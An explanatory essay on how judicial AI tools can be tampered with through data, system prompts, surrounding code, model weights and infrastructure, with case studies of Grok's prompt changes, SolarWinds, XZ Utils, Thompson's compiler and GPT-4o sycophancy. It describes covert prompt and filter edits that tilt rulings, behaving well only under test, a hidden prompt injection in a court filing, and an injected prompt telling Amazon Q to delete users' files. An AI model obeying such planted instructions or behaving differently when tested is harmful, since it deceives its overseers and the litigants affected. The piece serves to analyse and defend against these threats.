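# Tampering with judicial AI: code changes, system updates and the people who control the machine

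## What a judicial AI is made of and who can change it

Judicial AI is software that assigns cases, summarises material, drafts documents, or recommends or makes decisions in court proceedings. It keeps changing after a court adopts it, as developers fix faults, suppliers release new versions and administrators install updates, mostly for good reasons. Tampering means changing the software in order to alter what happens in cases. Litigants, and often judges, have no ordinary way of noticing it. Someone who tampers with a judge's software need not appear in the case, whereas a judge who takes a bribe still has to sign a ruling that others can read.

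Courts already use a good deal of this software. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public register of digital tools for courts. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools in the register, most of them European. Of the 51 added in 2025, 33 support decisions in some way, a trend that CEPEJ links to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. CEPEJ also notes that countries have no systematic way to measure how the tools affect justice. Without a record of how a tool normally behaves, an abnormal change caused by tampering is hard to see.

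### Four uses

A litigant who can choose the judge has some influence over the ruling. Poland's justice ministry runs a system called SLPS that assigns cases to judges at random. North Macedonia introduced a similar system in 2010, partly to stop anyone steering cases in the government's favour. That system contained no AI, and the steering continued. *AI, Judges and Judgement*, a paper by the former British justice secretary Robert Buckland, recounts the conviction of one court president for distributing politically important cases by hand, and similar allegations against many others. Judges close to the governing party received the trials of high officials. On that account, the court president bypassed the random draw and did not have to break it.

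According to *JudgeGPT*, a comparison of judicial AI in Brazil, China and the United States (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), Brazil's Supreme Court has a tool called MARIA that drafts summaries and headnotes for its opinions, and the justices then edit and approve the drafts. A headnote is a short statement of what a case decided. Many later readers read only the headnote, so a skewed one can do harm long after the case is over.

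Drafting with AI has reached a large scale at another Brazilian court, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which has the last word on non-constitutional matters. The STJ reports that its tool, STJ Logos, helped to draft 261,117 decisions between February 2025 and June 2026, which works out at about 184,000 a year. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) describes a system in China that covers 85 procedures, from filing to preparing documents. Shenzhen's judges averaged 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and courts in dozens more cities are to receive the system.

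Outsiders cannot always tell which of these things a tool is doing. Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an "AI clerk" from the company Learned Hand. In CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), the court's executive officer said that six judges and their research attorneys mainly use it for research, summarising motions and help with drafting tentative rulings. Weeks later, in Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026), the supervising judge of the civil division denied that judges were using generative AI to draft orders. Both statements may be true if a tentative ruling does not count as an order. The court also says that it tests the tool on motions it has already decided, but its contract permits tests on live cases.

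No known court lets an AI decide cases alone. CEPEJ, whose register covers mainly Europe, has received no reports of a fully automated decision process without human supervision. Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 forbids judges to base a ruling on AI output alone. Ferrari and colleagues mention regional "robojudges" in China, but the president of China's top court told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must stay assistive and that only judges bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026). Estonia's "robot judge", which still appears in the literature, including Buckland's paper, comes from 2019 press stories. The Estonian government denied having any such project.

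### The layers, from the court file to the chip

Suppose a clerk asks an AI tool to draft a ruling. The application code collects the court file, searches a database for relevant law, places both after a set of standing instructions and passes the whole text to the model. The model turns the text into numbers, runs them through its weights and produces the draft one fragment at a time. All this software runs on an operating system and the chips that do the arithmetic. Someone who can change any of these layers can change the draft.

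The top layer consists of the court records and the statutes and earlier rulings that the search retrieves. A model given the wrong precedent will rely on it, even if nothing else in the system has been changed. Court clerks add to the records, as do parties through their filings, and database administrators can change any of this material. In January 2026 the STJ's technology committee heard that a database migration would slow down case-law searches for about a week, according to minutes that put the planned document base at around 30 million items (STJ, 2026). The slowdown was only an inconvenience, but the people who move such a database can affect which law reaches the judge. Judges' own staff may also gain some control. In December 2025 the committee saw a new tool, meant for judges' chambers, for organising and updating internal collections of material (STJ, 2025). Some of the material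 now comes from AI. Analysts maintain one search database by hand, but the court automatically generates abstracts of selected judgments for another, so a fault in one tool may introduce errors into the material that another tool uses.

The next component is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before it sees a case. They might set the form of a ruling or the sources to prefer when authorities conflict. The prompt is ordinary text, and a one-sentence edit affects every case that follows. The company or court team that runs the tool can normally edit it. Logos also lets each chamber write its own saved commands and share them through a central library, which the court encourages. These commands are separate from the system prompt but work in much the same way. Staff with no programming skill can use them to change how the tool writes drafts, and a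 command that one chamber words badly or deceptively spreads to every chamber that copies it.

The application code connects the system's other parts. Altered code could drop a document before the model reads it or replace a paragraph after the model writes it. Developers at the court or its vendor write this code, and anyone with the right to deploy a new version can change what runs. Most developers also use libraries written by outsiders. These libraries are part of the system's supply chain, which is all the outside code, models, data and services that go into it.

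Model weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set by training and determine how an AI model responds. Inspecting them does not show how the model will treat a given case, which is one reason a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a chosen trigger, is hard to rule out. The company that trained the model can change the weights by training it further. If a court keeps a copy on its own machines, an administrator with write access can replace the file. If the court reaches the model over the internet, the provider controls which version it uses. Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so in Los Angeles the court holds the case records, a start-up holds the application and three much larger companies hold the weights.

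The model runs on an operating system and its drivers. The operating system controls which program may open which file, and a driver lets it use a particular device, such as the graphics processor that does most of a model's arithmetic. Suppliers write both, and system administrators at the court or its cloud host install them. Courts cannot postpone these changes indefinitely. In December 2025 the STJ's committee learned that the court had to migrate one of its core systems because maintenance for it had ended, and that some temporary instability was expected, according to the committee's minutes (STJ, 2025). Changes also come with ordinary purchases, as when the court renewed its Microsoft licences and AI functions came with the platforms its staff already used.

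The chips are the lowest layer. They run firmware, small built-in programs that the manufacturer writes and can update. Anyone with physical access to the machine can also swap the hardware. The STJ has bought servers with graphics processors to run AI internally "without technological dependence", in the words of its management report. This gives it more control over the upper layers, but outside suppliers still provide the processors and their drivers.

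Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so their order matters. An administrator who inspects the application code sees whatever text the operating system supplies, so a doctored operating system can show the original code while running an altered version.

### Privileged operators

A privileged operator is a person or body able to change the system or its records. The most obvious are administrators, who keep the machines running, can read and replace almost any file, and can often edit the logs that would show they had done so. Developers have less power over the current system but more over the next version, because they write it. A supplier of the application, model, cloud service or chip can affect many courts with one update, and the courts may never learn which of its employees made the change.

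A ministry or a court's leadership may have no password itself, but it hires, pays and instructs the people who do. Buckland warns that states that create the code and control access to it could steer politically sensitive cases while appearing impartial. His evidence for courts is thin (the North Macedonian affair involved no AI), but the affair shows that a person in authority may only need to override the system.

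Judges are mostly missing from this list. In Los Angeles they take no part in contract negotiations, for ethical reasons. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology committee, told CalMatters that she had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. The contract, worth roughly $314,000, includes a plan to test it in criminal, family and probate divisions. CEPEJ calls security a responsibility that courts and AI providers share. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a layer that neither of them made.

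SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a plaintiff who hid instructions to AI in a US court filing in white three-point type. Litigants are not privileged operators, and hiding instructions in a filing is a separate threat that needs no access to the system.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Most attempts to control changes to software rely on two tools from cryptography. The simpler is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A common method, SHA-256, cuts a file of any size into blocks, mixes each block into a running value by fixed steps and ends with 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on every computer, but changing a single bit in a file of model weights hundreds of gigabytes long changes about half the bits of the hash. Since there are far more possible files than hashes, some files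 must share one, but no published method finds such a pair for SHA-256, and blind search would take around 2^128 attempts. A court that recorded the hash of the weights it tested could recompute it every morning to check whether the file had changed. This check doesn't show whether the original file was any good, and it is worthless if the person who swaps the file can also overwrite the recorded hash.

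A digital signature shows who approved a file, which a hash alone cannot do, and that the file has not changed since. The signer's software generates a pair of linked keys; the signer keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a file, the software computes its hash and combines it with the secret key. Anyone can then run the file, the signature and the public key through a check that succeeds only if the matching secret key made the signature and the file is unaltered. Many devices use this check to refuse updates that their supplier has not signed. However, a signature identifies a key, not the person using it, so a thief who copies the secret key can also sign files. A developer with authority to sign can also sign a version with a backdoor in it, and the check will succeed.

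### A hypothetical small-claims system

Suppose a small-claims system drafts 200,000 rulings a year for judges to sign, slightly more than the yearly pace of Logos. Ferrari and colleagues report that the average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. At that rate, the hypothetical system would serve about a hundred judges. (At Shenzhen's 744 cases per judge, it would serve about 270.) A judge with 8.6 rulings to sign in an eight-hour day has less than an hour for each, including time for hearings and procedural orders.

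If someone altered the system so that one draft in a hundred favoured the wrong side, this would affect 2,000 rulings a year, about as many as one Brazilian judge closes in total. A corrupt judge acting alone would have to sell every case on the docket to do that much damage, and people would probably talk. Each judge using the altered system would receive 20 altered drafts a year, roughly one every twelve working days. The judge would have to notice that a fluent draft had reached the wrong result, and even then would most likely put it down to an ordinary error of the kind language models make anyway.

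### Volokh's argument

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that courts should in principle accept a program as a judge if its written opinions persuade expert evaluators at least as well as those of average human judges. The whole proposal depends on the condition that the program "can be adequately protected against hacking and similar attacks". Volokh discusses hacking in only about six of the article's 58 pages.

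Volokh first considers who might tamper with a judicial AI. Outsiders might break in and modify the code, or rogue designers might build in a backdoor and sell access to it. Designers might also simply obey their superiors, for example if the AI company is a frequent litigant in high-stakes cases or has an owner who wants to control the legal system. He imagines a supreme court of programs, secretly altered to vote as the hackers wish, but only in cases that contain a triggering cue. His list leaves out a court's own administrators, the supplier of an operating system and ministries, so it would not cover the North Macedonian court president. But the case of the obedient designer would also apply if the state took the company's place, because the superior giving the orders would then be a party to every prosecution.

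Volokh's second premise is that human judges can also be "hacked", through bribes or through threats to them and their families. He cites an account of Chicago in the 1970s and 1980s that says half the judges in the country's largest circuit court system would sell a ruling or give in to pressure, and a report that killings of judges in Mexico have frightened their colleagues. A corrupt president can also choose a justice for the sake of one case. Volokh therefore sees replacing judges with software as trading one set of weaknesses for another, since a program has no family to threaten or salary to lose, but its code can be modified. This slightly understates the program's weaknesses, because its administrator can be bribed, and so can the rogue designer on Volokh's own list. Replacing judges with software shifts the target to the privileged operators, who are fewer, lack a judge's security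 of tenure and are unknown to the litigants.

Two further premises count against AI. The first is that one program will handle far more cases than one judge, possibly all the cases in a jurisdiction, so an attacker gains much more by altering it than by bribing a single judge. Using several rival programs would reduce that gain, but one of them might still decide a large share of the cases. Volokh concedes that human failings can be systemic too, since judges share backgrounds and prejudices, and that a credible threat of violence or electoral defeat can sway much of a judiciary. He still thinks mass hacking is the greater danger. The second premise is that the failures of AI are unfamiliar. Lawyers know roughly how human judges go wrong and have some idea how to spot it. Nobody expects a set of magic words to make a human judge rule for one side, but this is at least conceivable with a program,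 and no one knows how likely it is.

Volokh's "tentative sense" is that these problems do not categorically rule out AI judging, especially if it makes justice much faster, cheaper and less prone to human bias. He adds that the same worries apply to AI law clerks, where a supervising judge may spot some of the problems but not all. Every court described above uses AI to assist judges in this way, so this side remark is the most useful part of his argument for now.

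His remedies are also tentative. The first is to audit the code for backdoors, more effectively than casino regulators audit slot machines. He acknowledges that this would be difficult because a successful AI judge will probably depend on machine learning, whose results people cannot easily read. An audit of the application code would not explain the model's weights. It would also cover only the copy the auditors received, and the court might be running a different one.

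The second remedy is to publish the source code. This makes backdoors harder to hide, and if the public can also run the program, an advocacy group that suspects bias can test for it without asking the government's permission. But litigants can run it too. A rich one could try thousands of versions of an argument and file whichever one exploits a flaw, much as wealthy parties now rehearse before mock juries. Elsewhere in the article, Volokh suggests keeping several separately designed programs, which could vote on factual questions and replace any one of them that proved too easy to hack.

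He also expects military and security agencies to develop general solutions that courts can adopt, because these agencies will need AI systems that resist the same attacks and they take security more seriously than civilian bodies do. This expectation is reasonable for outsiders who break in, but much weaker for insiders. An army wants its systems to obey its commanders, whereas a court needs a system that the people in charge cannot secretly redirect, and it must be able to show this to a losing party who trusts none of them.

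Later sections test these premises one at a time. The sections on changes to the program code, to the model and to the operating system, drivers and chips cover outsiders and rogue designers. The sections on administrators and suppliers and on the Polish ministry cover the designer who obeys orders. The sections on approving updates and on proving which system produced a ruling examine what an audit or published source can achieve, and whether general security engineering has delivered what Volokh hoped for. The section on checking rulings without trusting the software covers scale and unfamiliar failures.

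## Changes to the program code around the model

Volokh's rogue designer builds a backdoor into the judicial AI. It is easier to change the AI's rulings by altering the code around the model, which controls what the model receives and what the judge sees. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop about attacks on AI, that repairing a model may mean retraining it at considerable expense. One person can change the surrounding code, or change it back, in a few minutes.

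### From a developer's edit to the court's server

Suppose the small-claims system misreads dates on scanned leases, and a developer fixes the fault by editing four lines of code. The developer submits the edit to the repository, a shared store that records each version of the code and who changed it. A colleague reads the four lines and approves them. A build server then collects the approved code and the outside libraries it relies on, and assembles them into a package that a computer can run. Automated tests run the package on sample cases, the vendor signs and releases it, and an administrator at the court installs it.

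Only the colleague's review involves anyone reading code, and it covers four lines. The libraries may run to hundreds of thousands of lines that nobody at the vendor has read, and the build server may fetch newer versions of them automatically. Someone who controls that server can add code after the review, and someone who can swap the package between the tests and the signature can get the vendor to sign a program that nobody tested. A tired colleague may also approve the four lines without reading them, and many teams let senior staff skip the review when a fault is urgent.

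The system can change further after the package reaches the court. System prompts, settings and lists of preferred sources often sit in a database so that staff can edit them without waiting for a new release, and those edits may get no review.

The US federal courts show how far installed copies of a program can drift from the released version. They manage their cases with CM/ECF, a system from the 1990s that contains no AI. For *CM/ECF Path Analysis*, a study done for 18F, a software consultancy inside the US government, Bielen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) interviewed more than 100 people and found more than 200 versions in use. Courts often changed the code themselves to meet local needs or work around bugs, and the consultants warned that these changes could introduce vulnerabilities. US senator Ron Wyden (2025) wrote to the chief justice and attached an earlier letter, which quotes a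 further finding from the government's review that the courts' central office has only limited information about how secure each court's system is. If a court had altered its copy to do something improper, the central office would probably not have known.

To speed up changes, 18F's follow-up report, *Experiment & Iterate on Administrative Office of the US Court’s CM/ECF System*, advises the courts to create small teams that can make and deploy changes without permission from anyone outside the team. This is ordinary good practice in software, because small, frequent releases are easier to test and undo. This independence is in tension with separation of duties, the rule that no one person can both make a change and put it into use. A team can follow that rule by having one member check another's changes, but this gives little protection if the danger is an instruction from the team's own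 superiors, because both members answer to the same boss.

### How a few lines can tilt rulings

Suppose that 60,000 of the small-claims system's 200,000 rulings a year are in disputes between a company and a customer, and that the evidence is almost evenly balanced in one in twenty of these. Someone with access to the system prompt adds a sentence telling the model to give more weight to records made in the ordinary course of business when accounts conflict. A reviewer might well approve the change, because it sounds like a rule of evidence and in some courts would be close to one. But companies keep such records and customers mostly don't, so the sentence could push up to 3,000 rulings a year towards companies.

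An edit to the search for precedents would be harder to spot. Suppose the search finds the twenty most relevant earlier rulings and passes the best five to the model. Someone could edit the filter that removes overruled decisions so that it also removes three valid ones that favour tenants. The model would then write its draft from the remaining rulings, and every case it cited would be real and correctly quoted. A judge who checked the draft for invented cases would find none. The judge would notice the omission only if they already knew the missing precedents.

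Some edits can single out particular litigants. An application that combines several models, as Learned Hand's does, needs code to choose between them. One extra rule in that code could send every claim against a certain landlord to an older model, or to the usual model with a different prompt. All other claims would go through the ordinary system, so the average error rate across all cases would barely change.

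The model would still pass its own tests after any of these edits, because those tests put fixed questions directly to the model. The court's morning check of the weights would also produce the same hash. Running whole cases through the entire application, as Los Angeles does with motions it has already decided, is a better check. It might well expose the altered prompt if the court repeated the test after every edit and included enough close cases. It would miss the rule about the landlord unless the sample included one of that landlord's cases. Software can also behave well only when it detects a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did when it cut emissions under laboratory conditions.

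Code can also change a text after the model has produced it. In 2019 India's Supreme Court dismissed two members of staff after the word "not" disappeared from an order in a case against the businessman Anil Ambani. No AI was involved, but *Analyzing the Endeavours of the Supreme Court of India* (Verma, 2023) relates the case to the court's plan to transcribe hearings with AI. If someone deliberately made such a tool drop a word, the omission could easily pass for a transcription error, and it would be harder to trace to a person than the change to the Ambani order.

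### Grok in 2025

Grok is a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Its maker, xAI, has publicly blamed three episodes of bad behaviour on changes to Grok's instructions. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, an xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the prompt without approval.

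The same article reports that someone changed the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, after which Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not name the person responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* guessed that it was Musk but said it had no proof. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted.

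xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. The company said that whoever made the change had "circumvented" it, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

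Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update of its own. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company changed code "upstream" of the chatbot, which brought back a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement at length. The company's engineers ran experiments and concluded that three lines had led Grok to echo extremist posts. These lines told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. The update ran for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and said it would publish the new prompt. NDTV's *'We Deeply Apologise': Elon Musk's xAI After Grok's Pro-Hitler Remarks* quotes the company as saying that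 the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

According to xAI's account, which outsiders could not check, a few sentences of plain English made a commercial chatbot praise Hitler without any retraining. One sceptic, Ian Bicking, thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone, because a small change of prompt does not make other companies' models produce racist output. He may be right that Grok's model was unusually easy to influence. If so, the choice of model would matter more to a court, but the prompt would still be just as much of a risk.

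The promise to publish the prompts did not help much in July, because the published text was only part of what Grok was running. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, the developer Simon Willison quoted Bicking's objection and picked out two lines in the prompt xAI had published as the likely cause. Two days later xAI blamed different lines, which had never appeared in the published prompts. The company was copying prompts to its public page by hand, and Willison urged it to make the page update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

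Grok's users noticed both incidents quickly because the answers were absurd and public. The small-claims system drafts roughly 800 rulings per working day, each for one judge and two parties. If a bad update favoured landlords in a few of them, people would be unlikely to notice and publicise the error.

### SolarWinds and the US federal courts

xAI's changes came from inside the company. In the SolarWinds case, outsiders got into the build server of a software company and used its updates to reach its customers. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program with which administrators monitor their networks. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the hackers had access to its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tried out their ability to insert code into Orion. The real insertions went into versions that the company released between March and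 June 2020.

The SolarWinds hackers inserted their backdoor while the company's Orion software was being built. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that assisted the investigation, describes a hidden program on the build server that replaced one source file with a doctored copy when a build of Orion started and restored the original when the build ended. The hackers took care that the swap would not cause the build to fail, since a failure would have alerted developers. They never altered the source code in the repository, so a reviewer could have read every line of it and found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished program as usual, so customers received the backdoor with a valid signature.

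Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions. SolarWinds estimates that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of them, partly because some customers never installed the update or ran it on servers without internet access. The company has an interest in a low figure, but it says that government estimates agree. The security firm FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the attack when it traced a break-in on its own systems to Orion, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. This was in December 2020, about nine months after the first tainted release. In April 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

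The US federal courts also used Orion, and suspended it everywhere that December. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021) announced the suspension along with an "apparent compromise" of the confidentiality of CM/ECF, the courts' filing system. Courts would now accept the most sensitive documents only on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and would keep them on a computer with no connection to CM/ECF. According to The Record's *Official*, Jerrold Nadler, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, later said that the breach of the filing system was not part of the SolarWinds attack. The loss of a monitoring tool is therefore the only effect on the courts that one can confidently trace to SolarWinds.

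Hackers broke into CM/ECF again in 2025, and Wyden's letter cites a press report that they used weaknesses discovered five years earlier. Several courts went back to paper for all sealed filings, which reduced public access to court records. *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* (2025) reports that a Court Watch reporter asked clerks in a dozen districts for documents that judges had since unsealed, and got no response half the time. In March 2026 the judiciary moved up its replacement of CM/ECF by two to three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026).

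These accounts all describe stolen secrets, and none mentions an altered filing or ruling. Spies generally want to read documents secretly, and changing them would add to the risk of being caught. But the hackers chose what code to put into Orion. If they had broken into the build server of a company that supplies drafting software to courts, they could just as easily have inserted code that filters precedents, and the courts would have installed it as a routine update.

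### XZ Utils and Amazon Q

An attacker can tamper with a program without breaking in, by becoming one of its trusted developers. XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 a person using the name Jia Tan began to send in useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually became a maintainer, with the right to publish new versions, and in February and March 2024 released two that contained a backdoor. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected machine through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

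Jia Tan disguised most of the harmful code as compression test files. The instruction that activated it appeared only in the packaged release that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository, so anyone reading the repository saw inert files with no sign of what they were for.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while measuring the speed of unrelated software. Freund noticed that SSH logins took about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ Utils, and announced the discovery on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and a few frequently updated systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. The original CM/ECF ran on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which is built from Fedora. If the backdoor had been slightly faster, it might eventually have given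 Jia Tan access to many court servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

A cruder attack in July 2025 targeted Amazon Q, an AI assistant that helps programmers write code. Its extension for a popular code editor had close to a million installations. On 13 July a hacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add material to the extension's public repository, including a prompt, written in English, that instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the altered extension to users on 17 July and investigated on 23 July after an outside report. The company said that a syntax error had stopped the prompt from running and that no customer lost anything. The hacker told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

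Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before releasing the backdoor, but the Amazon hacker got into a release within days. The hacker's payload was a paragraph of English instructions, which security scanners are unlikely to flag because they look for harmful code. In a judicial AI, a paragraph telling the assistant to prefer one side's evidence would look more innocent than one telling it to wipe a disk.

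### Thompson's compiler and the limits of published source

No reviewer stopped the change before release in any of these cases. One response is to let many more people read the code, which is part of the case for Volokh's proposal to publish the source code of an AI judge. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why this may not be enough, however many people read the code. He published the lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

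A program called a compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a machine runs. Thompson imagines altering a compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password that always works. The login program's source remains unchanged, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the alteration.

Thompson then hides the alteration to the compiler as well. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually translate each new version of it with the previous one. So Thompson adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into the new version. This requires code that can reproduce itself, and the lecture begins by showing that a short program can print its own complete text. The attacker translates the altered source once, installs the resulting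 compiler, and deletes both alterations from the source. From then on, the clean source of the compiler produces an altered compiler, and the clean source of the login program produces a program that accepts the secret password. Someone could read every line of both sources and find nothing, because the alterations now exist only in the translated programs.

Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves. He added that the same trick would work in other programs that handle code, and even in the instructions built into a processor. Thompson had built such a compiler at Bell Labs in the 1970s, and the programmer Russ Cox published its code in 2023.

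A compiler that corrupts its successors is hard to keep working, because it must still recognise its targets after other people rewrite them. Attackers have mostly used simpler methods to the same end. The SolarWinds hackers swapped a file during the build. In 2015 someone circulated doctored copies of Apple's programming tools in China, and developers who used them released apps with hidden code that was not in their own source. The more practical worry for a court is that the program it runs is not the source code itself, and several people are involved in turning one into the other.

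Suppose the small-claims court publishes all its source code. A tenants' group reads the filter on precedents and confirms that it removes only overruled decisions. The group then builds its own copy, runs a thousand old cases through it and finds no bias. Both findings are correct, but the copy on the court's server may be different, either because the build was compromised or because an administrator edited it later. Reproducible builds, which let anyone check that the published source yields the released program, can solve much of this problem and are also part of the best reply to Thompson. They don't cover a system prompt that staff edit in a database. Prompts aren't compiled, so an operator can easily run a version other than the published one, and xAI seems to have done so by accident.

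Publication is still useful. It forces a dishonest operator to maintain a secret version alongside the public one, and the difference between them is evidence if an investigator obtains both. It also speeds up the investigation once someone is suspicious. Within days of Freund's message, strangers around the world had analysed the XZ backdoor and explained how it worked, because they could all download the same files. After Grok's July failure, outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of which instructions had been running. A losing party in a small-claims case would be in the same position, unless the court had kept a copy of the exact prompt, filters and routing rules that produced the ruling.

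## Changes to the model itself

A court that keeps the exact prompt, filters and routing rules behind a ruling still cannot reproduce the ruling if the model has changed since. Training is the basic way to change a model. A training program repeatedly compares the model's output with the output it should have produced and adjusts every weight slightly to narrow the gap. A supplier that retrains a model from scratch gets an entirely new set of weights.

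Fine-tuning briefly continues a model's training on a small, specialised collection of text, such as a court's past rulings. It costs far less than retraining. A common variant, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that the software adds to them. These numbers are often stored in a separate file, so a court that hashes only the main file would not notice a new set.

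Suppliers also compress models to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and rounding each weight to 8 bits halves that. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared full and compressed versions of several models. On a test of general knowledge, a Llama model of this size scored 78.2 per cent in full and 77.8 per cent compressed. Compression completely changes the file's hash but hardly changes the model's average behaviour. Cai and colleagues warn that it might still introduce biases, which an average score would not reveal.

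If a court uses the model over the internet, the supplier can also replace it without changing its name. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT, and users saw the same name throughout. Many suppliers sell access to fixed versions that they promise not to change. These suit a court better, but the court cannot hash a file on someone else's computer, so it has to trust the promise.

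### An honest update that went wrong

One of those GPT-4o updates made the model flatter its users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited the flattery.

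The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released it. No test before release measured flattery. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Staff edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

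A drafting tool with the same fault would tend to agree with whoever was using it. If a judge typed a provisional view into the small-claims system, the draft would support that view more firmly than the evidence justified, and the judge would probably like it. A supplier that trained the next version on judges' ratings would then make the fault worse. OpenAI noticed its mistake in three days with the help of its many users, but judges would have little reason to complain about drafts that agreed with them.

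An insider who wanted to bias a model could also hide a change among the several others in such an update. If someone later noticed the bias, the supplier could plausibly call it another honest mistake.

### Testing which model is answering

A customer of a hosted model sees only the text it produces, and asking the model its name is not a reliable way to identify it. When Cai and colleagues gave three models a system prompt saying that they were Llama, made by Meta, the models usually identified themselves as Llama. Even without such a prompt, models could rarely state their own size or whether they were compressed.

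Fingerprinting is more reliable. A program sends a fixed set of questions, converts the replies into numbers and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check 24 services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. In 11 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. One service sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In a trial on six services that the researchers had set up, the method wrongly flagged a genuine service 3 per cent of the time and missed a substitution 5 per cent of the time. A court would presumably buy from an official supplier, so the 11 mismatches are weak evidence about the services courts use.

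Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models that passed, is more worrying for courts. Its fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower there on a test of legal reasoning than on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut short its reasoning before it answered, to save money. A court that regularly reran a set of old cases would have quickly noticed the drop, which it would have missed by checking only the model's identity.

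A supplier can make substitution harder to detect by substituting only some of the time. Cai and colleagues examined a test that compares a large sample of replies with a sample from the genuine model. When a compressed version produced a fifth of the replies, the test flagged the substitution in about 5 per cent of trials, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest supplier.

A newer method does much better. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that runs the genuine model on the auditor's own machine and measures how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. The score of a reply is

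z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where the sums run over the fragments of text in the reply. For each fragment, s is its surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gives it), H is the surprise to expect on average at that point, and σ² is the variance. A reply from the genuine model should score near zero and seldom above 3. A different model will use some fragments that the genuine one considers unlikely, which pushes the score up.

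Honest suppliers complicate this because they run the same model with different settings, especially temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Changing such a setting shifts all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the batch if it finds more of these than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

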